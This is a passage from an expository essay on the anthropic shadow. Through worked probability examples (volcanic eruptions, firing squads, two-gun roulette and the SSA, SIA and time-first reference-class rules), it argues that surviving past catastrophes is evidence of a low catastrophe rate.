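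The table applies both calculations to the survivors who saw two eruptions in 22 periods, with Q set at 0.1. It compares the observed rate of 1/11 with the corrected rate of 1/2.

| Probability | If P = 1/11 | If P = 1/2 | Rate favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eruptions in 22 periods | 28.4% | 0.0055% | 1/11, by about 5,150 to 1 |
| None fatal, given two eruptions | 1% | 1% | Neither |
| None fatal in 22 periods | 15.3% | 0.00019% | 1/11, by about 79,000 to 1 |
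| Two eruptions, given that none was fatal | 1.9% | 28.4% | 1/2, by about 15 to 1 |
| Two eruptions and none fatal | 0.28% | 0.000055% | 1/11, by about 5,150 to 1 |

Survival alone favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1. Given survival, the observed frequency favours the higher rate by about 15 to 1, which is the effect defenders of the shadow have in mind. Dividing 79,000 by 15 leaves odds of about 5,150 to 1 for the lower rate, allowing for rounding, the same odds Jacob would reach after seeing two heads in 22 flips. Survivors who started with even odds between the two rates should therefore be more than 99.9% confident that the lower rate, 1/11, is correct.

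Suppose there are ten million low-risk planets, with P at 1/11, and ten million high-risk planets, with P at 1/2. After 22 periods, about 1.5 million of the low-risk planets still have life, and about 28,400 of those have had exactly two eruptions. Only about 19 of the high-risk planets still have life, and five or six of those have had exactly two. Two eruptions are therefore much more typical of a surviving high-risk planet than of a surviving low-risk one. But if an outsider picked one of the twenty million planets at random and found that it had life and exactly two past eruptions, it would almost certainly be a low-risk planet.

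A longer record strengthens the case for the lower rate. With 20 eruptions in 220 periods, the observed frequency, given survival, favours a rate of 1/2 by about 700 billion to 1, but survival through all 220 periods favours 1/11 by about 10^49 to 1. The overall odds in favour of 1/11 therefore rise to about 10^37 to 1.

The cancellation depends on some of the model's assumptions. Thomas assumes that Jack knows Q. If Jack doesn't, his survival after two eruptions is some evidence that eruptions are less deadly than he feared. It is still no evidence about P, provided he sees no connection between how often eruptions happen and how deadly they are. If he suspects that frequent eruptions tend to be mild, his survival is some reason to raise his estimate of P. The cancellation also requires Jack to have found every eruption. If erosion has removed some traces, he doesn't know k, and his survival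 is some reason to think that few eruptions are missing from the record. An estimate that corrected for erosion but ignored survival would be slightly too high.

### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

With P at 1/2 and Q at 0.1, Ćirković's overconfidence parameter η is 5.5. Thomas explains the number by imagining Jack at a moment when he knows that no eruption was fatal but has not yet looked at the geological record. If Jack now learns that P is 1/2, he should expect about two eruptions in the 22 periods. That is 5.5 times fewer than the eleven he would expect from P alone, because a history with eleven eruptions would almost certainly have included a fatal one.

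Jack can use this to predict the record if he knows P, but he needs to infer P from the record. His survival is evidence that there were unusually few eruptions if he already knows P, but once he knows the number of eruptions, surviving is not evidence that P is unusually high.

Thomas grants defenders of the shadow that, when Jack already knows no eruption was fatal, learning that the frequency is 1/11 is strong evidence for a P near 1/2, since that value makes the frequency most probable. Their mistake is to conclude that Jack should end up believing P is near 1/2. Before he looked at the frequency, he already had much stronger evidence from 22 safe generations that P was low.

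Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, the error of judging a hypothesis by a new piece of evidence while ignoring how probable it was beforehand. His standard example is a medical test that misses fewer than 1% of the people who have a disease. Jones's negative result is strong evidence that Jones is healthy, but a doctor who was already almost certain of the diagnosis may still believe Jones is ill. Suppose, for illustration, that the symptoms had made the doctor 99.9% confident, and that the test misses exactly 1% of cases and never gives a false alarm. The odds of disease start at 999 to 1 and fall to about 10 to 1, so the doctor should still be about 91% confident that Jones is ill. In the volcano example, the odds of 79,000 to 1 from survival correspond to the doctor's earlier confidence, and the observed frequency corresponds to the negative test.

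### Catastrophes that leave nobody alive

If Q is zero, every eruption is fatal and survivors can only find an empty record. Jack can be sure that there were no eruptions before he has looked at a single rock. When one takes survival first, the two factors become

Pr(no eruptions | P) = Pr(life survives n periods | P) × Pr(empty record | survival, P) = (1 − P)^n × 1

Once we know that life survived, the contents of the record give no further evidence about the rate. Thomas agrees with Tegmark and Bostrom and with Ćirković and colleagues on this, but disagrees with them about the other factor, the probability that life lasts through all 22 periods. That probability is about 12% if P is 1/11 and about one in 4 million if P is 1/2. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 515,000 to 1, compared with 79,000 to 1 when one eruption in ten left survivors.

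On this account, the deadlier catastrophes are, the more survival reveals about how often they happen. η implies the opposite because it ignores how improbable survival was. Thomas compares Jack's survival to the wide holes in the net that someone designed for Sarah's pond.

Zero would still be too low an estimate of P, just as it would be for the chance of heads on a coin that has never landed heads. After 22 periods without an eruption, the 95% upper bound on P is about 13% per period for both Jack and Jill.

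### Conditioning on survival

Jonas Moss raised the most precise objection in the comments on Crisford's post. Moss distinguished a bird's-eye view from a worm's-eye view. A bird sees every planet, whether its sky has turned green or not. Worms, in Moss's version of the example, cannot live under a green sky, so they only ever see planets where it is blue. Moss argued that a worm should therefore use the likelihood conditional on a blue sky. In the notation of the P–Q model, with Q now the probability that the sky stays blue after a catastrophe, this is

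Pr(k catastrophes | blue sky, P) = (n choose k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k / (1 − P + PQ)^n

The numerator is the ordinary likelihood. Moss divides it by the probability that the sky is still blue, which removes the evidence that a blue sky provides. For survivors with two eruptions in 22 periods, this leaves the 15 to 1 ratio in favour of a P of 1/2.

To defend this, Moss imagined someone outside the universe who receives one sample world from a person who has promised never to show a world with a green sky. That person generates worlds until one has a blue sky. Crisford replied that this is very different from a case in which people either exist or don't, especially if there is only one world.

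Even for the outsider, whether Moss's formula is right depends on how the person generates the worlds. If they choose P once and rerun history with the same P until a blue sky appears, the outsider is sure to see a blue sky whatever P is, so seeing one is no evidence about P and the conditional likelihood is correct. The salesman who always shows his customer a dam that never failed uses this kind of procedure. If the person instead draws a new P for every attempt, attempts with a high P fail more often and drop out. A blue-sky world then probably has a low P, and the ordinary likelihood is correct, even though the outsider never sees a green sky.

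A procedure can also end without selecting an observer. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes a computer simulation of a universe in which beings may or may not arise. The program returns the details of one being chosen at random, or reports that there were none. If the same rule applied only to people alive after the 22nd period on a single planet, it would return somebody in about two runs in a million when P is 1/2, and in about 15 in a hundred when P is 1/11. Receiving any survivor's record would then favour the lower rate.

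Moss's formula might suit a universe with many planets that all share the same P. If P is 1/2, about one planet in 515,000 has life after 22 periods. With many millions of planets, life would almost certainly survive on some of them at either rate. Crisford takes this possibility seriously but finds that it isn't enough, because the anthropic shadow returns in full only if people also treat themselves as a random draw from those who live at the same point in their planet's history as they do. Crisford considers that choice arbitrary.

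Moss later marked the comment as no longer endorsed. In an exchange about Russian roulette, Moss had come to think it incoherent to treat survival as certain when estimating a danger but as uncertain when deciding whether to face it again. Moss was still uncomfortable pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence.

Will Howard made and then withdrew a similar objection in the online discussion of Thomas's paper. He imagined a game in which players draw balls from a jar, with replacement, and die if they draw a red one. After many rounds, the survivors must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. They have seen only green balls, so they will all judge the jar safe and draw again, whatever it contains. This seemed irrational to him, but he then simulated the game and concluded that ordinary Bayesian updating gave the best strategy.

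Suppose, for example, that 1,000 players have jars with 2% red balls and another 1,000 have jars with 20%. After 22 rounds, about 641 players with the safer jars and about seven with the more dangerous ones are still alive. If all the survivors draw again, about 14 die, compared with about 65 if they all take the fixed risk. The seven with dangerous jars would do better to take the fixed risk, but they have no evidence that distinguishes them from the other 641.

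To keep the upward correction, a defender must remove the factor (1 − P + PQ)^n from the likelihood, which means denying that survival is evidence about P for the survivor. Pointing out that survivors' records contain too few catastrophes doesn't justify removing it, since the same is true of records kept under a blue sky. The defender has to maintain that the Earth's long survival gives Jill evidence about its volcanoes that it cannot give Jack.

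## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

The usual reason for thinking that Jack's survival can't be evidence for him is that he could not have observed anything else. This relies on a general premise that an observation carries no information if the observer could not have failed to make it. Philosophers debated that premise long before Ćirković wrote about catastrophes, and their standard example is a man in front of a firing squad.

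### The firing squad

In John Leslie's book *Universes*, fifty sharpshooters fire at a condemned prisoner and all of them miss. In Richard Swinburne's version, twelve marksmen fire twelve rounds each, and all 144 shots miss. Leslie and Swinburne both think it would be absurd for the prisoner to dismiss the question of why he survived on the grounds that, if they had hit him, he would not be there to ask it. He has every reason to look for an explanation, and an obvious one is that the marksmen meant to miss.

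Suppose that a marksman who aims to kill misses one time in 100, and that the misses are independent. The probability that all fifty marksmen miss by accident is then 10^−100, whereas if they had agreed to miss, it is practically 1. Even if the prisoner had put the chance of such an agreement at one in a million, he should now favour it over fifty separate accidents by about 10^94 to 1. The assumption of independence matters because a careless armourer could have misaligned the sights on all fifty rifles. The prisoner may be unable to tell this from a plot, but he can rule out fifty unrelated accidents.

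Leslie and Swinburne were writing about fine-tuning, the apparent fact that the constants of physics lie in the narrow ranges that permit life. Some people say this needs no explanation because nobody could have observed a universe without life. Leslie and Swinburne thought that reply was no better than the prisoner dismissing his survival on the same grounds.

The philosopher Elliott Sober defended the shrug. He treats the argument for a designer of the universe as a comparison of likelihoods, and he objects that the comparison must allow for how the observation came about, as it must for the fish in Eddington's net. Applied to the prisoner, this means comparing two probabilities:

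Pr(I find that I am alive | they meant to miss, and I am able to look)

Pr(I find that I am alive | they meant to hit, and I am able to look)

Both probabilities are 1, since anyone able to look is alive. On this reasoning, the prisoner's survival favours neither hypothesis. A spectator, however, could have seen a corpse. For her, the probability of seeing the prisoner alive is close to zero if the marksmen meant to hit, so she may conclude that they meant to miss. The prisoner and the spectator could discuss what happened in the yard, agree on all of it, and still reach different conclusions about the marksmen.

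Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2005 that Sober's argument treats too much as background information. Before the volley, the prisoner knows that *if* he is able to look afterwards, he will find himself alive. This is true whatever the marksmen intend, and it belongs in the background. But he doesn't yet know that he *will* be able to look. The probability of that is practically 1 if the marksmen mean to miss and 10^−100 if they mean to hit. Sober's comparison puts this fact in the background too, although it depended on the volley. A doctor who took a patient's test result as given before calculating how probable it was could show in the same way that no test is ever informative.

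Both sides accept that people should use all their evidence, including what they know about how it was collected. Kotzen writes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that most philosophers agree on this but disagree about how to put it into practice. He too concludes that the anthropic-bias objection to the fine-tuning argument fails.

### What someone could have seen and what could have happened

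"I could not have observed otherwise" is easily confused with "it could not have been otherwise". The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he could well have died. Whether his survival is evidence of the marksmen's intentions depends on whether he could have died. If he had been certain to survive whatever they intended, he could learn nothing about their intentions from surviving.

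Rolston (1991), reviewing *Universes*, highlights another of Leslie's analogies, in which a fishing apparatus can catch only fish exactly 23.2576 inches long. An angler lowers it into a lake and brings up a fish. Although he could not have caught a fish of any other length, he could have caught nothing. So if he had thought the lake was unlikely to hold fish of that length, he has learned something surprising about the lake.

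The prisoner's case also works without death. Suppose the marksmen shoot at a dummy while the prisoner lies drugged in his cell. If all fifty miss, a guard wakes him on Friday; otherwise he sleeps until Sunday. When he wakes on Friday, he knows that every shot missed. He could not have observed anything else on a Friday, but few people would tell him to ignore this evidence. His suspicion that the marksmen meant to miss should be as strong as if they had been shooting at him. Anyone who accepts this inference but rejects the original one has to explain why the prisoner can't make the same inference when the alternative to waking on Friday was death instead of two more days of sleep.

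The premise holds for the net from Sarah's shed, because its holes would have been the same whatever lived in the pond. But the Earth is less likely to survive if the rate of catastrophe is higher, so Thomas counts its survival as evidence about that rate.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* raises a further problem for the view that existence should never surprise anyone. Many cosmologists and philosophers explain why the Earth suits life by the huge number of planets, a few of which were bound to suit it by chance. If existence needed no explanation, the other planets would add nothing, because life on the only planet in the universe would be equally unsurprising. For the same reason, the fine-tuning of the physical constants could not be evidence for a multiverse. Crisford finds this too far-fetched to accept, but it won't trouble people who already reject the argument for a multiverse.

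### Two guns

Crisford also tests the premise with a version of Russian roulette that uses two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at herself, pulls the trigger and survives. She must then play again, with either the same gun or the other one.

By Bayes's rule, the odds that she is holding the safer gun are 999 to 1. If her survival carried no information, the odds would still be even, and she would have no reason to prefer one gun to the other. A trivial bribe would be enough to make her switch. The two policies have very different results:

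| Policy | Chance of surviving both rounds |
|---|---|
| Keep the same gun | ½ × 0.999² + ½ × 0.001² = 49.9% |
| Switch guns | ½ × 0.999 × 0.001 + ½ × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.0999% |

Players who keep their gun survive if their first choice was lucky, which it is half the time, while those who switch are certain to fire the dangerous gun once. If a million people played, about 500,000 would survive the first round. About 499,000 of these would survive the second if they all kept their guns, but only about 1,000 would if they all switched.

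This settles which policy is better for anyone who wants to survive, but Crisford grants that it doesn't prove the even odds wrong as a statement of belief. A player could work out the table before the game, resolve to keep whatever gun she picked, and still say after the first round that she has no idea which one it is. Her position is consistent, but her stated odds play no part in her decision, and if she acted on them she would probably die. Estimates of catastrophic risk are supposed to help people decide how much to spend on protection and which dangers to avoid. A defender of the shadow who answers the example this way would have to advise people to ignore the corrected estimates when they act.

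The player could also be more consistent and treat her survival as certain in both rounds. Both guns would then look harmless to her, since she would assign zero probability to dying with either. This difficulty led Moss to give up the conditional likelihood.

Crisford applies the example to planets. Suppose people know that one of two planets in their solar system has catastrophes much more often than the other, but they don't know which. They evolved on one of them and find few catastrophes in its past. Someone who dismissed this record because survivors would always find one like it might see no reason to stay, and could end up moving everyone to the dangerous planet.

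### Choosing in advance how to reason

Some opponents of the shadow conclude from such cases that shadow reasoning is in general reflectively inconsistent, meaning that a person who used it would choose a different method for her future self if she could choose in advance.

Imagine a woman who is about to face a danger of unknown size. She plans what to do if she survives. For each action open to her, she can calculate

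Σ Pr(H) × Pr(survival | H) × (value of the action if H is true)

where Σ means that she adds up the results for all the hypotheses H about the danger. The best plan is the action with the highest total. The cases in which she dies make no difference to this choice, because the plan is never carried out in them. The first two factors multiplied together are the numerator of Bayes's rule with survival as the evidence. The best plan is therefore the one her future self would choose if she updated on her survival in the ordinary way. Before the danger, even a believer in the shadow has no survival to take as given, so she should accept the calculation and instruct her future self accordingly.

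Another way to reach the same result is to replace death with a state in which the woman still exists and observes but can never act again. If every outcome has the same value as before, she has the same choices with the same consequences, so the best plan is also the same. But in this version nothing limits what she can observe, so there can be no anthropic shadow.

The example of the two guns showed only that one action was better than another. A forecasting contest can show that one stated probability is better than another. A player receives a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have tails on both sides. Before each toss, she states a probability p that it will land heads. Her friend then gets £1,000 × (1 − p²) if it lands tails and £1,000 × (1 − (1 − p)²) if it lands heads. Under this rule, her friend's expected payment is highest when she states the probability she actually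 believes. The first time the coin lands heads, the player dies, but her friend still gets the money.

Suppose the coin lands tails ten times in a row. Out of 1,024 players with two-tailed coins and 1,024 with fair ones, all of the first group and on average one of the second would still be alive, so the chance of heads on the next toss is about 1 in 2,050. If the player's survival is no evidence about the coin, she should still put that chance at 25%, a forecast that would cost her friend about £62 on average at this toss. A player who cared about her friend and could commit to her forecasts before the game would choose 1 in 2,050 for this toss, whatever she thought about the anthropic shadow.

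This argument applies even to a single decision after a single escape, but it requires someone who existed before the danger and who cares what happens in the runs of the game that she doesn't survive. It also doesn't guarantee that the future will resemble the past. If somebody swaps the coin after the tenth toss, ten tails are no guide to the eleventh. Similarly, a prisoner who survived a firing squad because the marksmen agreed to miss can expect a second volley to miss too, but he can't expect this if he survived because their sights were misaligned and the armourer has since corrected them.

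### Games that give no reason to stop

One defence of the anthropic shadow starts from games in which the outcome that would teach a player most also ends the game. On this view, players can't learn the rules by playing, because any outcome that would show them the game is a bad one also removes them from it.

In one such game, a player fires a six-chambered revolver at a valuable vase. The gun has either one or five loaded chambers, with equal probability, and the player spins the drum before every shot. The player earns £100 each time the chamber is empty. A live round destroys the vase and ends the game, but the player can stop before then and take the vase home. If n is the number of loaded chambers, a player who never stops wins £100 × (6 − n)/n on average, which is £500 with one loaded chamber and £20 with five.

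If the vase is worth £200, the player should begin, since the average of £500 and £20 is £260. After the first empty chamber, the odds that the gun has only one bullet are 5 to 1, and the expected winnings from going on rise to £420. Each further empty chamber raises the expected winnings again. An empty chamber therefore never gives the player a reason to stop, even though a player with five bullets in the gun would do far better to take the vase. A player who updates on every shot makes the same choices as one who ignores them all.

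The defence concludes that players still in the game gain nothing from their survival. In this game they do gain nothing they can use, but their beliefs should still change. After one shot, the odds that a surviving player has the safer gun rise from even to 5 to 1, as anyone could confirm by counting the guns of many surviving players. This doesn't change what the players do, because it strengthens the case for what they were already going to do.

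This depends on the players having been free to refuse from the start. Suppose the vase is worth £300, so that it would be better not to begin, but the host insists on one shot and the chamber is empty. Continuing is now worth £420, so the player should go on. A player who learned nothing from the first shot would still value continuing at £260 and take the vase. Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, describes a dinner party where every guest has to play a revolver game. The host offers a guest who has survived it $100 to keep playing, and Dynomight thinks the guest should accept. In his view, such puzzles depend on a narrow technical question and only seem to be about the possibility of not existing.

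The result also depends on the risk being constant. Suppose the gun starts with one bullet, and after every shot a hidden coin toss decides whether another is added. A player who ignores having survived would expect three loaded chambers by the fifth shot, which is a 50% risk. But players whose guns filled up quickly have mostly died, so someone who has survived four shots should expect about 2.6 loaded chambers, which is a risk of about 44%. A player willing to accept a risk of up to 45% for one last shot should therefore take it, but would wrongly decline if they ignored having survived the first four.

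Humanity's exposure to supervolcanoes resembles the compulsory shot. Nobody chose it, but what people learn from the past can change how much they spend on protection. Keeping a nuclear arsenal is closer to the voluntary game, because governments can decide each year whether to continue. If they judge the danger only by whether a catastrophe has happened yet, and the underlying risk doesn't change, each year without one can only encourage them. A government that started out too optimistic will not learn this from its own survival and would need some other source, such as an engineer's study of how warning systems fail.

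### People who were not there beforehand

The premise holds in some restricted cases. It is true of the salesman's customer, and of the *contents* of Jack's empty record when every eruption is fatal. And if a player freely repeats a gamble at constant risk, surviving will never give him a reason to stop. But a survivor can't dismiss survival as evidence merely because he could not have observed his own death.

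However, the prisoner, the roulette player and the woman making plans all existed before the danger and could have formed an opinion about it in advance, whereas nobody was there to do so before the Earth's first supervolcanic eruption. A defender of the anthropic shadow might accept the reasoning about the firing squad and still think this difference matters.

Suppose a woman learns that fifty marksmen once fired at her grandfather, years before he had any children, and that all of them missed. If they had hit him, she would never have existed, so she had no earlier opinion to update and no chance to choose a policy. Even so, it would be strange for her to think that fifty accidental misses were as good an explanation as a plot to spare him. A historian from another family, reading the same files, would think the plot far more likely, and she has no evidence about the marksmen that the historian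 lacks.

The defender can answer that her confidence depends on the historian, who would have existed whatever the marksmen did, and that the Earth's history has no such outside observer. Thomas invented his Martians to supply such observers. But whether people on the real Earth may reason as if they might have been Martians, or might never have existed, depends on how they should assign probabilities to being one observer rather than another.

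## What the rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world imply

The two best-known rules for assigning probabilities to which observer one is are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under both, survival is evidence of safety. Another rule supports the anthropic shadow, but hardly anyone has defended it.

### Two rules and a reference class

According to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom formulated in *Anthropic Bias*, people should reason as if they were random draws from their reference class. The reference class is a set of observers, such as all humans who ever live, but SSA doesn't specify which set to use. Burock applies SSA to 5,003 people who each receive an emerald, 3 of them in one group and 5,000 in another. Someone who has an emerald and knows nothing else about their group should be 5,000/5,003, or 99.94%, confident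 of being in the larger one.

In that example, people are unsure only of their place in the world, but usually they are also unsure what the world is like. As Haggstrom (2022) explains, a follower of SSA then starts from an ordinary prior for what the world is like and updates it on finding themselves in a particular body at a particular place and time. A follower of SIA does the same, but first multiplies the probability of each possible world by the number of relevant observers in it and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Under SIA, a person's own existence is therefore evidence for a populous world.

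In the earlier example, two possible worlds are equally probable, one with 10 people and one with 100, and Jacob would exist in either. A follower of SSA who learns that they are Jacob favours the smaller world by 10 to 1. A follower of SIA starts out favouring the larger world by 10 to 1, so learning that they are Jacob returns them to even odds.

For the general case, let w be a possible world. Let N(w) be the number of people in it who belong to the reference class, and m(w) the number of those whose situation matches everything one knows about one's own. With ∝ for "is proportional to", the rules are

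SSA: Pr(w | evidence) ∝ Pr(w) × m(w) / N(w)

SIA: Pr(w | evidence) ∝ Pr(w) × N(w) × m(w) / N(w) = Pr(w) × m(w)

Under SIA, N(w) cancels, so the choice of reference class doesn't matter as long as the class includes everyone whose situation matches ours. Under SSA, N(w) remains, so the choice can change the answer. Haggstrom considers these the main candidate rules but thinks it is far from clear that either is correct.

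### The Cold War under both rules

Jessica Taylor had assumed that SSA would support the anthropic shadow if the universe contained only one inhabited planet. She changed her mind after working through an example about the Cold War.

In Taylor's model, humanity has a latent risk, which is the probability that a cold war would wipe it out if one happened. The latent risk is either 99% or 10%, and a cold war either happens or doesn't, which gives four equally probable cases. A billion people live before the time of the war, and another billion live afterwards unless a war wipes humanity out. For simplicity, she leaves out the people who live during the war.

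| History | Credence under SSA, before knowing one's place | People who ever live | Credence under SIA, before knowing one's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, war, extinction | 24.75% | 1 billion | 14.3% |
| High risk, war, survival | 0.25% | 2 billion | 0.3% |
| High risk, no war | 25% | 2 billion | 28.9% |
| Low risk, war, extinction | 2.5% | 1 billion | 1.4% |
| Low risk, war, survival | 22.5% | 2 billion | 26.0% |
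| Low risk, no war | 25% | 2 billion | 28.9% |

Under SSA, the high-risk histories have a total probability of 50%. Under SIA, the total is only 43.6%, because extinction halves the population and is more common when the risk is high.

Suppose a woman learns she lives after a cold war. This rules out every history except the two in which a war happened and humanity survived. Half of all people live after the war in both, so that share does not change the odds between them. Under SSA, the odds in favour of low risk are 22.5 to 0.25, or 90 to 1. SIA gives the same odds before rounding. Either way, she should put the probability of high risk at 1/91, or about 1.1%. If she believed in the anthropic shadow and took her survival as given, she would have left it at 50%.

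The rules agree because two billion people live in both of the remaining histories, so dividing by N(w) affects both equally. SSA and SIA give different answers only if the worlds that are still possible have different populations. That was the case before the woman knew that she lived after the war, because some of the possible worlds ended with one billion people. The rules would agree for any pair of risks, not just Taylor's 99% and 10%, because both would still compare the two chances of survival, as Bayes's rule does for the dam.

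### When survivors don't know how long the future will be

Survivors usually don't know how many people will come after them, and this can make the rules give different answers. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, trammell, a commenter affiliated with the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, gave the example of a world that lasts at most three years and has one observer each year. The world may be destroyed at the end of each of the first two years. The risk each time is either one half or one tenth, and both are equally probable at the start.

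The observer in the second year knows that the world survived the first. Under SIA, this is all that matters. The chance of surviving the first year is 0.5 under the high risk and 0.9 under the low one, so the high risk now has a probability of 0.5/1.4, or 36%. Under SSA, the length of the future matters too. If the world ends after two years, the observer is one of two people, and if it lasts for three, one of three. The probabilities of being the second-year observer are therefore

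High risk: 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.208

Low risk: 0.09 × 1/2 + 0.81 × 1/3 = 0.315

This gives the high risk a probability of 0.208/0.523, or 40%.

SSA gives the extra four percentage points because it favours worlds in which few people are still to come, and a high risk makes such worlds more common. The increase is not a weak anthropic shadow, because it has nothing to do with the danger in the first year. If the world could last for only two years, the observer would have survived the same danger, but both rules would give 36%.

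This preference for short futures is the basis of the Doomsday Argument, which philosophers attribute to the physicist Brandon Carter and which John Leslie developed. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, gives a version in which humanity has a known one-half chance of dying out early, after 100 billion people have lived, and an equal chance of lasting until 100 quadrillion have lived. Someone learns that they are the 70 billionth person. Under SSA, the probability of having that birth rank is 1 in 100 billion if humanity dies out early and 1 in 100 quadrillion if it doesn't, so the birth rank favours early extinction by a million to one. SIA starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the long future, because it contains a million times as many people. The two factors cancel.

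The Doomsday Argument is about how many people are still to come, and it would apply even to a species that had never faced any danger. The anthropic shadow is supposed to weaken what people can learn from dangers they have survived, whereas the Doomsday Argument can strengthen it. In a simpler example from the same discussion, the world lasts at most two years, and the risk that it ends after the first is either one half or zero. In the first year, SSA gives the one-half risk a probability of 60% and SIA gives it 50%. In the second, both give it 33%. Someone using SSA learns more from surviving than someone using SIA, because survival also removes the earlier reason to expect a short future. For this reason, trammell objects to calling the disagreement between the rules an anthropic shadow.

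Not everyone agrees that SIA defeats the Doomsday Argument. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, presents a version meant to work under both rules, and derives a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year. He compares civilisations to urns and their members to balls, numbered in the order they were added. Suppose there are twenty balls in ten urns, and a ball drawn from the whole collection has the number 3 on it. An arrangement in which five urns contain a ball numbered 3 is then five times as probable as one in which only one does, so the draw is evidence against a few very full urns. But this calculation treats the total number of balls as independent of how they are distributed. If the number of urns is fixed instead, fuller urns mean more balls in total, and the extra weight SIA gives to large populations again cancels the shift towards short futures. *Noonday argument*, a paper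 in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, argues that the Doomsday Argument can work for an outside observer but fails when people apply it to themselves.

### Many planets and a rule that starts from the date

The anthropic shadow is more plausible in a universe with many inhabited planets. Suppose each planet has had a cold war, and the risk of not surviving it was the same for all of them, either 99% or 10%. A billion people lived on each planet before the war, and another billion live on each planet that survived.

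Under SIA, the odds are still 90 to 1 in favour of low risk, because 90 times as many people live after a cold war if the risk is low. Under SSA, with everyone who ever lives in the reference class, the answer changes slightly. With 100 planets, about one person in 101 lives after the war if the risk is high, compared with about 90 in 190 if it is low. The odds in favour of low risk are then about 48 to 1, and the probability of high risk is about 2%.

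The answer changes far more under the time-first rule, which fixes the present date and then treats people as random draws from everyone alive at that date across all worlds. This amounts to SSA with a reference class limited to people at the same stage of their planet's history. Everyone in this class lives after a cold war, so finding oneself alive after one is certain under either risk. The only remaining evidence is that somebody survived somewhere. That is as informative as ordinary survival if there is just one planet, but if there are thousands, somebody was bound to survive under either risk.

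The table compares the rules for someone who lives after a cold war and started with even odds between the two risks. It assumes that the planets' fates are independent once the shared risk is fixed.

| Planets at the start | Probability of high risk under SIA | Under SSA, with everyone in the class | Under the time-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
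| 100 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 50% |

With a thousand planets, the shadow applies in full, and survival is not evidence for either risk over the other. *Against Anthropic Shadow* identified this combination of assumptions as necessary for the original argument. A stricter rule could give 50% even for a single planet. Under it, people would first choose a date at random, then a world with an observer alive at that date, while keeping their prior for the risk unchanged. This rule assumes that survival is not evidence about the risk, which a defender of the shadow needs to show. Trammell, who describes the rule, doubts that anyone endorses it.

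Even with many planets, the shadow depends on the planets sharing one unknown risk. Another commenter pointed out that if each planet has its own risk, some high and some low, SSA and SIA agree again. The time-first rule then agrees with them too. If half the planets have a risk of 99% and half a risk of 10%, low-risk planets outnumber high-risk ones by 90 to 1 among the survivors, so a random survivor should expect to live on a low-risk planet. A rate of vacuum decay that follows from the laws of physics could be the same everywhere, but a planet's rate of supervolcanic eruptions depends largely on its own geology, so survival would still be evidence about how the Earth differs from other planets.

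The shadow also weakens if the reference class includes people who were never in danger. Suppose there are a thousand safe planets alongside the thousand that had a cold war, and every surviving planet has a billion people today. If the risk was high, only ten of the endangered planets are likely to be left, and about 1% of people alive today live on one of them, compared with about 47% if the risk was low. A person who finds herself on an endangered planet should then put the probability of high risk at about 2%, even under the time-first rule. In Thomas's example, the people on the safe planets correspond to Jill, the Martian who exists whatever happens on Earth.

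### Why only people alive now?

Critics of the time-first rule consider its reference class arbitrary. In the example with a thousand planets, the probability of high risk is 2% if the class contains everyone who ever lives and 50% if it contains only those alive after the war. Bostrom himself holds that an anthropic argument is less trustworthy the more its conclusion depends on a particular reference class. Thomas observes that writers on the anthropic shadow have not explicitly discussed which class to use, although people who study anthropic reasoning more generally disagree about it.

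The rule also has odd implications over time. Suppose a second cold war is coming, with the same latent risk as the first. If the reference class is everyone who lives after the first war, surviving the second will be evidence of low risk, but having survived the first is not. If the class is instead updated over time, so that after the second war it includes only people who live after that war, surviving the second won't be evidence either. But before that war, people would want their future selves to treat survival as evidence, for the same reasons as the woman who planned what to do if she survived.

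Simpson warns against defining reference classes by recent landmarks. He was born at about 56° north and imagines knowing nothing about the world further north. From the number of people born south of him, he could make a reasonable guess at how many were born north of him. But if he counted only those born between the Mediterranean and his birthplace, he would find few people and might conclude that few lived further north. He thinks it would be a similar mistake to predict an imminent apocalypse because few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons. Any generation can pick a recent event and count itself among the first members of a new class.

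Turchin defends a narrow reference class by arguing that people should treat themselves as random draws from those who think about the same question, here those who can understand the anthropic shadow. Such "qualified observers" have existed in any number for only about fifty years, so hunter-gatherers and medieval scholars don't count. This is less arbitrary than picking a date, but someone still has to decide what the question is. The class of people who can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact, for example, is older and larger than the class of people who have heard of the anthropic shadow. Survival can still be informative under Turchin's definition. He accepts that people who discuss the subject decades after it arose have some evidence against a rate of one nuclear war every ten years.

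### Matching credences to chances

Thomas avoids having to choose between SSA and SIA. His rule that people should match their credences to known chances in ordinary situations is a version of the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle. In the Doomsday Argument, people apply this principle before they know anything about who they are, and then update on their birth rank. Thomas has them apply it only once their evidence picks out a single person and time in each world that is still possible. Someone who learns that they are the 70 billionth person should therefore put the probability of early extinction at one half, its known chance.

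The principle gives the ordinary answer for the Cold War too. Suppose that a fair coin decided whether the latent risk was 99% or 10%, and that a war happened. A woman knows that she is the 1.5 billionth person, who could be alive only if humanity survived. The chance that such a person would exist was 1% under the high risk and 90% under the low one, so the chance that the risk was high, given that she exists, is 1/91. She can set her credence to 1/91 without choosing a reference class.

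Thomas also derives what people should believe if they know less about themselves. If all I know is that I have some property G, my credence that I also have another property F should be

(expected number of people with both F and G) / (expected number of people with G)

In the Doomsday example, someone who knows only that they are a person should be about 99.9999% confident of a long future, because almost all the people one would expect to exist live in it. SIA gives this answer, but Thomas thinks its usual justification is weak. Supporters have offered what they call a "just-so story", in which each world draws its population at random from a stock of possible people, so each of them is more likely to exist if the world is large. Thomas doubts that anyone can take this seriously as cosmology. He also notes that if I can know that I exist without any evidence, my existence can't be evidence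 for anything else.

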